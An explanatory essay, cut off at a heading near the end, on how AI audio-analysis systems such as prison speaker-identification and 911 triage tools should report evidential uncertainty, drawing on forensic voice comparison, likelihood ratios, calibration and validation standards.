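# How AI Systems Should Report Uncertainty About Sensory Evidence to Human Decision Makers

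## What the problem is and the ideas needed to follow it

Prisons, emergency services and courts act on recorded or live telephone speech, and AI systems now analyze some of it. The system outputs a name, a transcript or an alert, and a person decides what to do about it. The question is what the system should also report about how strongly the audio supports its output.

Verus Voice AI, which LEO Technologies launched in July 2026 and sells to prisons, shows the difficulty. It monitors prisoners' phone calls and works out who is speaking (Stan, 2026, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*). Prisons normally attribute a call to the owner of the personal identification number (PIN) that the caller enters. But prisoners share, trade and steal PINs (Biometric Update, *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices faces and behavior*), so a PIN is weak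 proof of who is on the line. The software analyses the caller's voice and flags a possible mismatch with the PIN's owner. According to *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (Correctional News, 2026), the alerts go to investigators and facility staff, and qualified people review each finding before anyone acts.

One such alert might come from a call in which the caller spoke for a few seconds on a bad line with a fan running. The software reports that the speaker is probably not the prisoner whose number opened the call. An investigator can replay the recording, but will hear the same poor audio and has no independent way to measure the voice. A prisoner's phone access may depend on whether the investigator acts on the alert or ignores it.

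Ambulance dispatchers in Seattle face a similar problem with less time. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti monitors every emergency medical call in the city. When a call seems suitable for a nurse-staffed phone line, the software sends the dispatcher a message suggesting the nurse line instead of an immediate ambulance. A Seattle official quoted by EMS1 said the message can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. Dispatchers may ignore it without penalty. Even so, the fire department's medical director credited the prompts with a large rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department puts the rise at 32%, though a Corti news release had given 50%.

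In both places the operators stress that a human makes the decision, but that person still needs to know how good the evidence is.

### Why forensic audio is a useful comparison

Courts have worked on this problem for decades. In forensic voice comparison, an expert compares a recording of an unknown speaker with one of a known speaker to help the court decide whether they are the same person. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes why this is hard. The recordings may hold only a few seconds of speech, with background noise, a distant microphone or heavy file compression. Traditional telephone systems carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so much of a sound like "s" is lost. Differences in recording conditions, such as different phone lines, can make one person seem like two or hide a real difference between two voices.

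The court's position resembles the investigator's, because an expert listens to a noisy signal and reports to a lay person who cannot repeat the analysis, and somebody's liberty is at stake. Forensic science has already made some of the mistakes that AI developers might make. In the 1960s and 1970s, some advocates of comparing spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech over time, claimed almost perfect accuracy without the evidence to support it. Their word for the method, "voiceprint", fell into disrepute.

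The comparison has limits, most obviously scale. A forensic expert reports on one case at a time, while the prison company, which also calls itself LeoTech, advertises that it has processed more than a billion calls. A small bias in widely used software therefore affects far more cases than the same bias in one expert's hearing. But software is much easier to test. A developer can run it on thousands of recordings with known answers, then run the identical version again under worse conditions, which is more testing than a human listener would tolerate.

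The other large difference is context. Morrison and Enzinger hold that a forensic practitioner should assess the recordings without considering the rest of the case. Knowing about a confession, for example, could bias the practitioner's judgment, and the court would then count the confession twice, once directly and once through the voice evidence. Many AI systems are designed to have that context. Biometric Update reports that the Verus products are marketed as connecting a prisoner's communications with their movements and institutional history. A general-purpose model may pick up context from the wording of a user's question.

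### Propositions, likelihood ratios and odds

Forensic statisticians begin by stating what is in dispute as a pair of propositions, competing statements such as "the suspect spoke" and "someone else spoke". The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one proposition is true than if the other is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the suspect spoke) ÷ P(evidence, if someone else spoke)

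Morrison and Enzinger illustrate the calculation with simulated data on pitch. The voice on the disputed recording has an average pitch of 99 hertz. In their data, a recording of the known speaker has a 0.0360 probability of having an average pitch between 90 and 100 hertz, compared with 0.0066 for a recording of a randomly chosen man. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.45, so a pitch in that range is about five and a half times as probable if the voice is the known speaker's as it is if the voice is a randomly chosen man's.

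The top number measures how similar the voices are, and the bottom number measures how common such a voice is. Two recordings with a pitch near 120 hertz are similar, but that pitch is typical of men, so the match is weak evidence that the speaker is the same. Two recordings near 70 hertz are just as similar, but the match is much stronger evidence because few men have voices that low.

A ratio above 1 supports the first proposition and a ratio below 1 supports the second. A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both equally well and should not change how likely anyone thinks each one is.

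None of this yet gives the probability that the suspect spoke. For that, the decision maker also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds on the proposition before taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the odds afterwards, called the posterior odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

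This example borrows its setting from Morrison and Enzinger. Someone on an island of 101 people made a threatening call, and the suspect is initially as likely as anyone else to be the caller, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. An analyst compares the voices and reports a likelihood ratio of 30. The posterior odds are 1/100 × 30 = 0.3, so the probability that the suspect made the call is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. That is much higher than the initial probability of about 1%, but the suspect is still probably not the caller.

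Now suppose that phone records had already narrowed the field to the suspect and one other person, each equally likely. The prior odds are then even, so the same ratio of 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 1, and a probability of 30 ÷ 31, or about 97%. The probability changed because of information from outside the recordings, while the analyst's work stayed the same. This is one reason forensic scientists have long argued over who should supply the prior odds.

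The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of reading the likelihood ratio as the odds that the proposition is true. If the ratio is 30, it is correct to say "the evidence is 30 times more probable if the suspect spoke", but fallacious to say "it is 30 times more probable that the suspect spoke". The two statements sound similar, and experimenters have found judges and defence lawyers confusing them. The fallacy does no harm when the prior odds are even, but in the island example it gives a probability of 97% that the suspect spoke, when the correct figure is 23%.

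The same arithmetic applies to a system that screens calls in bulk. In an invented example, software screens 10,100 prison calls, 100 of them made by someone using another prisoner's number. It flags 60% of those 100 calls and 2% of the honest ones, so a flag is 30 times as likely on a dishonest call as on an honest one. That produces 60 correct flags and 200 false ones, so only about 23% of the flags are right. An investigator who hears only that the software rarely flags an honest caller would expect a much higher percentage.

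### Calibration and discrimination

A system's uncertainty estimates can have two separate faults, poor calibration and poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely the system's stated probabilities match how often its statements turn out true. About 80% of the statements to which a well-calibrated system assigns a probability of 80% should be true. Discrimination is how well the system's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or cases where one proposition is true from cases where the other is, whatever scale the scores are on.

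Two systems judge the same 100 pairs of recordings, and in half of the pairs both voices belong to one person. System A answers "50% probability of the same speaker" for every pair. Its calibration is perfect, because half of the pairs do have the same speaker, but it is useless because its answer never varies. System B answers 99% for each same-speaker pair and 90% for each different-speaker pair. Its discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knew to set the threshold at 95% would sort all 100 pairs correctly. But a reader who believed its figures would accept all 50 different-speaker pairs as probable matches.

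System B is easier to repair. Its numbers are in the right order, so a developer can test it on pairs with known answers, work out what probability each number corresponds to, and relabel the numbers accordingly. Relabelling cannot help System A, because pairs that were given the same number would still share a number afterwards.

Real speaker-recognition software often has System B's problem. Morrison and Enzinger explain that its scores separate speakers, but the absolute values of those scores have no meaning. A bank deciding whether to admit a caller can still use the scores, because it needs only a threshold. A court needs to know how strong the evidence is, so analysts convert the scores into likelihood ratios, usually by fitting logistic regression, a statistical model, to scores from known cases. If the conversion has worked, a ratio of 30 occurs 30 times as often among same-speaker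 pairs as among different-speaker pairs. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1 corresponds to System A and gives the court no useful information.

Stated probabilities also depend on how common dishonest calls are, while likelihood ratios do not. Suppose a developer calibrates a system on test calls of which half are dishonest. The system gives a call with a likelihood ratio of 30 a 97% probability of being dishonest, which is correct for the test calls. The developer then sells the system to a prison where one call in 101 is dishonest. The software and sound quality are the same, but only about 23% of the calls it flags at 97% are dishonest, because the 97% is based on even prior odds and the prison's odds are 1 to 100.

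### How a multimodal model produces an answer

Voice-comparison software produces a score, whereas a multimodal model, which takes in sound, images or video as well as text, can answer in sentences. A user can ask it anything, such as who is speaking, what the caller said or whether the caller sounds frightened. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual design of an audio-language model, which takes in sound and text, as a chain of three parts. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of numbers that describe the sound. A projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses to represent words, so that it can process the sound together with the user's typed question. The language model then writes the answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word, given the sound,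 the question and what it has written so far, then uses those probabilities to choose a word and adds it to the text. Models that answer questions about images often work similarly, and the speech model in *LLaSO* (2025) deliberately copies their structure.

Detail can disappear at more than one point along this chain. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) notes that most audio-language models use an encoder from speech-recognition software, typically a system called Whisper. Developers train such an encoder to recover words, which does little to preserve whatever else distinguishes one voice from another. Even if detail survives the encoder, the language model may make little use of it.

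The language model writes an answer whether or not it gets usable information from the recording. It has already learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which, and that is enough to produce a plausible sentence. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model that had never been trained on audio received slices of raw sound without an encoder. It produced fluent text that had nothing to do with the recording.

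On an ordinary bad line the effect is harder to notice, and Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of it. Suppose a caller says "I saw him at the site", and the telephone has removed most of the sound that distinguishes "site" from "fight". The user's question mentions an assault, so from the text alone "fight" is nine times as probable as "site". If the sound fits both words equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at nine to one for "fight". Even if the sound favours "site" by three to one, the odds for "fight" only fall to three to one, and the model will most likely write the wrong word. Training a language model to predict words from sound and text rewards it for combining the two in the same way, although it does not multiply the odds as a separate step.

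Relying on context makes sense for everyday transcription, since context usually points to the right word. But it can also inflate a model's test scores. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) uses "text prior" to mean how well a model can do on a listening test without any audio, by exploiting the wording of the questions and answer options. In an investigation, relying on context can mislead the reader. An investigator who already suspects an assault, mentions it in the question and gets back "I saw him at the fight" will take the sentence as fresh support from the recording, when most or all of the support came from the question.

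## Deciding what question the report should answer

People who send two recordings to a voice expert usually want to know whether the same person is speaking on both. Experts have long disagreed about whether to answer that question or a narrower one, and over the past half-century they have worded their conclusions in four main ways. An AI developer faces the same choice when deciding what a system should tell its users.

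### Four reports on one pair of recordings

Take an invented case. A man leaves a threatening voicemail, and the police have a recorded interview with a suspect. Both voices are low, both have the same regional accent, and both have an unusual "s". An expert judges these findings 30 times more probable if the suspect left the message than if another man with that accent did. The expert's report could take any of these forms:

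| Framework | How the report might read |
|---|---|
| Identification, exclusion or inconclusive | "The suspect left the voicemail" (or, from a more cautious expert, "inconclusive") |
| Posterior probability | "It is highly probable that the suspect left the voicemail" |
| UK Position Statement | "The voices are consistent with a single speaker, and the features they share are highly distinctive" |
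| Likelihood ratio | "The findings are 30 times more probable if the suspect left the voicemail than if another man with the same accent did" |

An expert who reports identifications compares the voices and decides whether they belong to the same speaker, answering "inconclusive" only in doubtful cases. Most British phoneticians gave yes-or-no answers until the late 1980s. French (2017), in *A Developmental History of Forensic Speaker Comparison in the UK*, recalls one who would call a speaker's identity "beyond reasonable doubt". Such answers appeal because many decision makers expect forensic evidence to come back as a match or a non-match, as Hughes and Rhodes (2018) report in *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence*. In an INTERPOL survey published in 2016, half of the 44 police agencies that could compare voices used this framework. But Morrison and Enzinger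 point out that a flat identification amounts to a probability of 100%. An expert who gives one is claiming to be infallible and to have evidence that no alibi could outweigh.

By about 1990 most British experts had moved to probability scales. French's scale had five steps in each direction, from "rather more likely than not" up to "satisfied" that the speakers were the same or different. The scale let experts admit doubt, and it used words rather than numbers because nobody had counted how common most features of speech are. French later saw that it led experts into the prosecutor's fallacy. If only five other people in the area share the features found on both recordings, the voice evidence alone gives a one-in-six probability that the suspect made the call, but an expert impressed by how rare the features are would have written "highly probable".

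To avoid that mistake, a small group of phoneticians from York and Cambridge developed a new framework, which French and Philip Harrison published in 2007 as the UK Position Statement. The expert first decides whether the voices are consistent with a single speaker, and can answer yes, no or no decision. If they are consistent, the expert rates how distinctive the shared features are on a five-point scale from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". Supporters valued the framework because the expert no longer gave a probability that the suspect was the speaker, and left that question to the court.

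The likelihood ratio, which experts report as a number or in words such as "moderate support", also leaves the decision to the court. Gold and French (2019), in *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons*, surveyed practitioners in 23 countries and found that use of frameworks built on the likelihood ratio had risen from 20% to around 60% since their 2011 survey. Use of probability scales had fallen from 40% to 24%, and use of the Position Statement from 31% to 13%. The *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from the American forensic standards body OSAC, lists all four frameworks as in current use, although practitioners in the UK have dropped the Position Statement.

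### The trouble with declaring a match

British experts dropped it largely because its first step was a yes-or-no decision on whether the voices were consistent. Critics call this a cliff edge because a tiny difference between two voices can reverse the conclusion. *A response to the UK position statement on forensic speaker comparison* (Rose and Morrison, 2009) made this criticism early on, and *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) explains that it applies to any method that begins by declaring a match.

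Suppose that software declares a match for 90% of same-speaker pairs and for 3% of different-speaker pairs. A match is then 90 ÷ 3 = 30 times as probable if the speaker is the same as if the speakers are different. A non-match is 97 ÷ 10, or about 10, times as probable if the speakers are different. Two pairs of recordings just on either side of the threshold are almost equally similar, yet one counts as fairly strong evidence for the same speaker and the other as evidence against. A pair that barely passes also gets the same ratio of 30 as a pair that passes easily. In 2016, President Obama's science advisers recommended this kind of procedure for forensic comparisons. Morrison and Thompson reply that it does not suit voices, because measurements of speech vary continuously and one person never says a word the same way twice. A ratio calculated directly from the measurements does not jump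 at a threshold.

In a rejoinder, *The UK position statement on forensic speaker comparison* (French, Nolan and colleagues, 2010), the British group defended its framework but accepted that analysts judge distinctiveness informally, from experience and general knowledge of language. In 2017 French still argued that no amount of research could supply figures for every feature of every accent, and that the figures would go out of date as accents changed. These are good reasons to doubt that experts can always put a number on the evidence, but they do not justify reducing similarity to a yes or a no. French came to agree, and his laboratory switched to likelihood ratios expressed in words, partly because the Position Statement gave no way to say how similar two voices were.

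### Who supplies the prior odds

The main argument for reporting a likelihood ratio is that it divides the work between the expert and the court. The expert has studied the recordings, while the court has heard the evidence about the alibi, the phone records and the witnesses' testimony. A posterior probability depends on both sets of evidence, so an expert who reports one must have relied on prior odds that the recordings don't provide.

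Morrison and Enzinger see two possible sources for the prior odds and object to both. If the expert picks them arbitrarily, two experts who agree about everything on the recordings may still report figures as far apart as the 23% and 97% in the island example. If the expert bases them on the other evidence in the case, the court will count that evidence twice. Morrison and Thompson add that experts may not realise they have chosen prior odds at all. An expert who states the prior odds lets the reader work back to the ratio, but reporting the ratio would be simpler.

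### Objections from the courts and from statisticians

The best-known legal setback for the likelihood ratio was *R v T*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in October 2010. In a murder trial, an expert, Mr Ryder, had compared the pattern, size, wear and damage of footwear marks with those of the appellant's Nike trainers. According to *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012), he testified to "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks. He had calculated a likelihood ratio but, as a statistician explained on StatsChat (2011), he did not tell the court. He also did not mention the table he used to turn ratios into words. A later post, *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It* (2012), describes the table, which gave "moderate support" for ratios from 10 to 100. A juror who starts from odds of 1 to 10 would reach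 even odds with a ratio of 10, and odds of 10 to 1 with a ratio of 100.

The judges held that the available footwear data were not reliable enough for an expert to base an opinion on mathematical formulae, according to LCCSA's *R v T (2010)* (2010), a solicitors' association's note on the case. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, Lord Justice Thomas said that an examiner who goes beyond saying that a shoe could or could not have made a mark should make clear that the view is subjective. He also said that the examiner should avoid the word "scientific", because it would suggest to jurors a precision the field lacks.

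Forensic scientists replied in *Evidence evaluation* (2011) that people might read the judgment as a rejection of the logical principles for weighing evidence. The court had reason to complain that the working was hidden and the data were limited, but those complaints do not favour reporting a posterior probability, which needs the same data and prior odds as well. The court's next ruling on the subject, *R v South* (2011), left the law in an odd position. According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), the ruling indicates that an expert may put an uncertain ratio into words, and may even state the probability that a particular shoe made the mark, as long as that probability is a personal judgement based on experience and not on systematic data.

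In *R v Slade* (2015), before the same court, French and Harrison provided results from an automatic voice comparison system for the appellants. French reports that the judges refused to admit the results but did not rule out such evidence in future cases. They saw no guarantee that the system's small set of comparison speakers represented the wider population, and they thought a jury would have no way to interpret the figures.

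Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, raised a more basic objection. Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio, and they argued that nothing in the theory justifies replacing that ratio with an expert's. The two ratios may differ because "someone else spoke" covers many possible speakers. The probability of the findings under that proposition is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each is to be the speaker if the suspect is not, and the expert may judge those weights differently.

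In the voicemail case, suppose the findings have a probability of 0.6 if the suspect spoke, 0.02 if a stranger with the same accent did and 0.3 if the suspect's brother did. An expert who considers only strangers will report a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 30. A juror may think that, if the suspect is innocent, the brother is as likely to be the caller as all the strangers put together. The probability of the findings if the suspect is innocent is then the average of 0.02 and 0.3, which is 0.16, and the juror's ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.16 = 3.75. By considering only strangers, the expert has therefore made a judgement about the rest of the case. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, want experts who report a ratio to show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions.

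In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call this a straw man. They write that nobody has ever proposed that jurors should simply adopt an expert's likelihood ratio. The expert explains the ratio, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust it. Gittelson and colleagues concede that jurors are very unlikely to think in terms of prior and posterior odds. They claim that the value of evidence is logically a likelihood ratio, but leave open how best to communicate it. They also worried about the effect of Lund and Iyer's argument on trials. Someone put it forward in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

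Both sides want the expert's assumptions disclosed. But Gittelson and colleagues rely on cross-examination to reveal them, and often there is none. Hughes and Rhodes report that British voice experts rarely appear in court. Police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers make decisions based on the expert's conclusion long before trial, often without seeing the report. An investigator who receives an AI system's alert is in much the same position, with nobody to question. For such readers, a ratio is safe only if it is presented with the assumptions behind it.

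### Choosing the alternative speaker

Every voice comparison requires deciding who else might have spoken, and the brother is one example. Morrison and Thompson illustrate the problem with hair color. In their example, witnesses agree that the offender was blond, and the suspect is blond too. The likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 if the crime took place in Stockholm, where perhaps 80% of people are blond, and 100 ÷ 1 = 100 if it took place in Beijing, where perhaps 1% are.

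The expert usually has to choose which alternative to test. In theory the defence provides it, but in Hughes and Rhodes's experience this happens in fewer than 5% of criminal cases, and sometimes the alternative can't be tested, for example because the man it names has left no recording or does not exist. Experts also usually write their reports between six weeks and 18 months before the trial, while the defence may not state its position until the week before.

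That choice is especially hard for voices, because a recording also reveals facts about the speaker, such as sex and accent, that narrow down who it could be. Some experts, including Morrison, compare the suspect only with people of the same sex and broad accent as the offender, and leave the court to judge how much the accent matters. Others count the accent as part of the evidence. Hughes and Rhodes give the example of a young man with an Australian accent who makes hoax emergency calls from phone boxes around Greater Manchester. The suspect is a young man with the same accent. The calls may be only slightly more probable if he made them than if another young Australian did. But most young Australians are in Australia and are unlikely to use a phone box in Manchester. The evidence is much stronger if the suspect is compared with the people who are actually in the area.

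Hughes and Rhodes divide voice evidence into a group level and an individual level. If 2% of the relevant population has a certain accent, a shared accent gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. The expert then assesses the finer features of the voice against other speakers with that accent. Because readers struggle with even one ratio, Hughes and Rhodes would give them a single conclusion and state the assumptions behind it.

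A single conclusion can hide conflicting evidence. In another of Hughes and Rhodes's examples, someone films an assault in a village in the Scottish Highlands. The attacker and the suspect both have London accents, but the finer features of their voices differ. If the accent gives a ratio of 50 and the finer features give one of 1/5 (invented figures), the combined ratio is 10 in favour of the same speaker, even though the finer features favour different speakers. Hughes and Rhodes accept that no single rule will cover every case.

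Developers of voice software have to choose which voices to compare a speaker with, usually once for thousands of calls. When a prison system checks whether the owner of a PIN is speaking, the realistic alternatives are other prisoners who can reach that phone, many of whom may come from the same area. If the developers took their comparison voices from the whole country, a local accent would look rare, and the system would overstate the evidence that the PIN's owner was speaking.

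### What a model's "90% sure" contains

When a multimodal model reports 90% confidence, the figure is at best a posterior probability. As in the example of "site" and "fight", the prior odds come from the prompt and the model's training, so the figure does not show how much the recording added. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If the context alone made the odds even, the recording multiplied them by 9, but if the context had already made them 9 to 1, the recording added nothing.

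This matters most to a user who already knows the context. Suppose an investigator has a tip that a prisoner is using someone else's PIN, and the tip justifies odds of 9 to 1. The investigator enters the tip in the prompt along with a recording so poor that it fits either speaker equally well. The model combines the two correctly and answers 90%. An investigator who treats this answer as fresh evidence will count the tip twice, multiplying 9 by 9 to reach odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, instead of 90%. Keeping the tip out of the prompt prevents this error, but the answer still isn't a likelihood ratio because it also reflects expectations the model learned in training. Developers need further measurements to separate those expectations from the evidence in the recording.

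The posterior probability is still the better report for some users. A deaf person whose phone picks up a noise at night wants to know whether it is a smoke alarm, and has little relevant information that the phone hasn't already used. Using the time and place makes the phone's answer more accurate, and a likelihood ratio would be useless to someone deciding whether to get out of bed. The system's prior odds do need to suit the place where people use it.

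The case of Seattle's ambulance dispatchers is less clear. They have seconds to act, which favours telling them directly how likely a call is to suit the nurse line. But they hear the same caller as the software, so its agreement with them is not an independent second opinion.

Reporting only the strength of the evidence is more useful to someone who has other evidence to combine with it, as the prison investigator does. It also suits a report that passes from police to prosecutors to a court, since each reader knows different things about the case and starts from different prior odds. A system that gives such readers a posterior probability should at least state the prior odds and context it used, so that readers can remove their effect.

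### Sounds, words, speakers and conduct

Users also need to know which proposition a figure refers to. Forensic scientists arrange propositions in a hierarchy, and Gittelson and colleagues say that experts should work at a level where they can help. For audio there are at least four levels: what a sound is, what someone said, who said it, and what the audio shows about the speaker's conduct.

Imagine a prison call in which a thud interrupts a man saying "bring the stuff on Friday". The recording may help to show whether the thud was a door or a blow. Telling whether he said "stuff" or "staff" depends on how those words sound on that line. Identifying the speaker depends on who else could have been using the phone, which is sometimes a short list. French notes that the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal, which in 2002 began to require acoustic measurements as part of expert voice identification,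 made an exception for recordings where the speakers are known and the only dispute is who said what.

The sound can hardly settle whether the man was arranging a drug delivery, which is a question about conduct. He might have been asking for clean clothes. An investigator would look for the answer in visitor logs, earlier calls and whatever turned up on Friday. A voice expert would normally leave the question to the investigator, but a multimodal model will usually answer it if asked.

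Uncertainty also builds up from one level to the next. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the transcript is right, a 90% probability that the system has named the right speaker and an 80% probability that the words refer to drugs. If these are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. An investigator who asks only whether the prisoner was arranging a delivery will get a single figure and will not know whether the doubt is about the words, the speaker or the meaning.

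## Testing the system on recordings like the one in the case

A report that the evidence is "30 times more probable" if the suspect spoke is worth little unless somebody has checked the system that produced the figure. Forensic scientists call this check validation. They run the system on pairs of recordings whose speakers they already know, recorded under conditions like those in the case, and see how good its answers are.

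### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

*Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes how an automatic system works. After someone has cut out the silences and the other speakers, the system takes a slice of speech about 20 milliseconds long and measures its energy at different frequencies. It summarises the shape of that spectrum in about 14 numbers, called features. It usually leaves out overall loudness, which depends partly on how far the speaker was from the microphone. Then it moves along 10 milliseconds and repeats this, so each second yields about 100 sets of features.

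A neural network next turns all those sets into a single list of a few hundred numbers, called an x-vector, whose length is the same for any recording. Developers train the network to tell apart several thousand speakers, using many recordings of each. They add noise, echo and compression to copies of the recordings so that the network learns to disregard recording conditions. The network's final output only distinguishes between the training speakers, and the suspect is not one of them, so the x-vector comes from an inner layer, which describes voices in general.

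A statistical model then compares the two x-vectors and produces a score. The score has to reflect how common such a voice is as well as how similar the two voices are, because the later steps cannot recover that information.

The last step converts the score into a likelihood ratio, which requires scores from many pairs of known origin. In an illustration from Morrison and colleagues, same-speaker pairs score +0.5 on average and different-speaker pairs score −1.5. Both sets of scores form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The two recordings in the case score +0.5. At that point the same-speaker curve has a height of 0.399 and the different-speaker curve a height of 0.054, so the likelihood ratio is 0.399 ÷ 0.054 = 7.39. With these two curves the whole conversion reduces to a straight line:

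natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio = 1 + 2 × score

Logistic regression, the usual method, also fits a straight line but copes better with scores that do not form neat bell curves.

### Why the known pairs must resemble the case

Both curves move when the recording conditions change, and a conversion fitted to the wrong curves gives the wrong ratio. Suppose instead that both recordings in the example come from a noisy prison line, and the shared noise makes different men sound more alike. Different-speaker pairs now score −0.5 on average, while same-speaker pairs still average +0.5. The height of the different-speaker curve at +0.5 is now 0.242, so the correct ratio is 0.399 ÷ 0.242, or about 1.65. A system that still used the old conversion would report 7.39.

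The old conversion can also give a ratio that is too low. If one recording is a phone call and the other a police interview, the difference between them might lower every score by 1. A pair that scores −0.5 should then get a ratio of 7.39, but the old conversion gives 1.

For this reason, one recording in each known pair should resemble the disputed recording and the other should resemble the recording of the suspect. They have to be similar in the telephone or microphone used, the noise, the file compression and the amount of speech. Morrison and colleagues cite experiments in which systems performed better when the training recordings were as short as the test recordings, rather than longer, and when the noise levels matched. The speakers should also come from the relevant population, which is the group the caller would belong to if the caller were not the suspect.

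The way people were speaking also matters. Robson and McDougall, in *The challenges of voice ID*, report that researchers at the University of York found whispered speech extremely difficult for automatic systems, while regional accents caused relatively little trouble. A system that passes tests on ordinary conversation might therefore fail on a whispered threat.

### Measuring how good the ratios are

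Once a system is producing likelihood ratios, testers need a way to mark them. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It gives each test pair a penalty, which for a same-speaker pair is log2(1 + 1/LR) and for a different-speaker pair is log2(1 + LR), where LR is the ratio the system gave. Cllr is half the sum of the two averages:

Cllr = ½ × (mean of log2(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + mean of log2(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs)

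A system that always answers 1 gets a penalty of log2(2) = 1 on every pair, so its Cllr is 1. Lower values are better. A tiny invented test with six pairs shows how the penalties add up:

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 10 | 0.14 |
| Same speaker | 100 | 0.01 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
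| Different speakers | 2 | 1.58 |

Each group of three has an average penalty of about 0.58, so Cllr is also about 0.58. The two misleading ratios, 0.5 for a same-speaker pair and 2 for a different-speaker pair, account for 91% of the total penalty, even though both are only mildly wrong.

A confident mistake raises Cllr far more. If the system had given the third same-speaker pair a ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the penalty for that pair would have been 6.66 and Cllr would have risen to 1.42, making the system worse than one that always answered 1. Its error rate would not have changed, because its ratios would still have been on the correct side of 1 for four of the six pairs. Forensic scientists prefer Cllr to a count of right and wrong answers mainly because it reflects the size of each mistake. Size matters because a court will give a ratio of 100 much more weight than a ratio of 2.

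### Why a small test cannot support a huge ratio

The straight line in the earlier example gives a ratio for any score, including scores far higher than any in the test. A score of 5 would produce a ratio of about 60,000. To justify such a figure, the developers would need to know how rarely recordings of different speakers score that high, which they can't learn from a small test.

If none of the 30 different-speaker pairs in a test reaches a certain score, the true proportion of such pairs that would reach it could still be quite high. Even if it were one in ten, there would be a 4% chance (0.9^30) of seeing none among 30. So even if every same-speaker pair reached the score, the test could not rule out that the score was only ten times as probable for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs. If none of 3,000 independent different-speaker pairs reached it, the same reasoning would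 support a ratio of about 1,000.

Pairs of recordings that share a speaker are not independent. The public test set forensic_eval_01 yields 9,720 different-speaker pairs from only 61 men. One man with an unusual voice can affect hundreds of those pairs, so a developer who reports thousands of comparisons should also report how many people were recorded.

### What the 2021 consensus requires

By 2021 many laboratories were running such tests, but they had no agreed way to decide whether a system had done well enough for court. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends a way to decide this for systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from measurements and data. Its 13 authors included staff of the German federal police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and two people who stayed anonymous.

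The practitioner should tell the court which propositions and relevant population the comparison used, and what the recording conditions were. The test recordings should reflect that population and those conditions. They should also come from people whose voices were not used to train the system, since testing on familiar voices overstates its performance. Whether the test data are close enough to the case is a matter of judgement. The practitioner should say so, give reasons for the judgement, and describe the data in enough detail for another expert to challenge it.

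A laboratory can test the system in advance under conditions it expects to meet, or run a new test for a particular case. If the case falls between conditions already tested, the practitioner may estimate performance from the existing results and explain how. The practitioner should stop the comparison if no tested conditions are close to those of the case and suitable data cannot be obtained, or if the system is poorly calibrated in the test.

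The report should include Cllr and a Tippett plot. The plot graphs every ratio from the test, with one curve for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. It can reveal faults that Cllr does not show, such as every ratio being too high. It also helps check the result in the case. If the test ratios ran from 1/1000 to 100 and the case produced 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, probably test data that did not match the case.

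The pass mark for Cllr is 1, which looks lenient, but the consensus defends it by arguing that weak evidence is still evidence. Four independent findings that each have a ratio of 3, for example, have a combined ratio of 81, which would be lost if each were discarded as too weak. This reasoning makes sense for a court that sees the ratio, because a poor but well-calibrated system mostly produces ratios near 1, and the court can give those little weight. It makes less sense when software turns the ratios into alerts, because an investigator who sees only the alert can't tell that the evidence behind it was weak.

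English judges had already raised some of these issues in *R v Slade* (2015), where they doubted that an automatic system's comparison speakers represented the wider population. According to Robson and McDougall, the defence offered results from a program called Batvox to show that the defendant was not the speaker on a covert recording. This was fresh evidence on appeal, which must meet a high standard. The judges thought that nobody had tested the technology rigorously enough or sufficiently explained how it worked. They allowed the appeal on other grounds.

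The kind of validation report the consensus describes would resolve the complaint about testing and much of the complaint about the comparison speakers, but it would not by itself make the system understandable to a jury. The courts also have not applied one standard to all voice evidence. *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales* reviews the UK case law and finds the courts' reasoning inconsistent.

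### Listeners against a tested system

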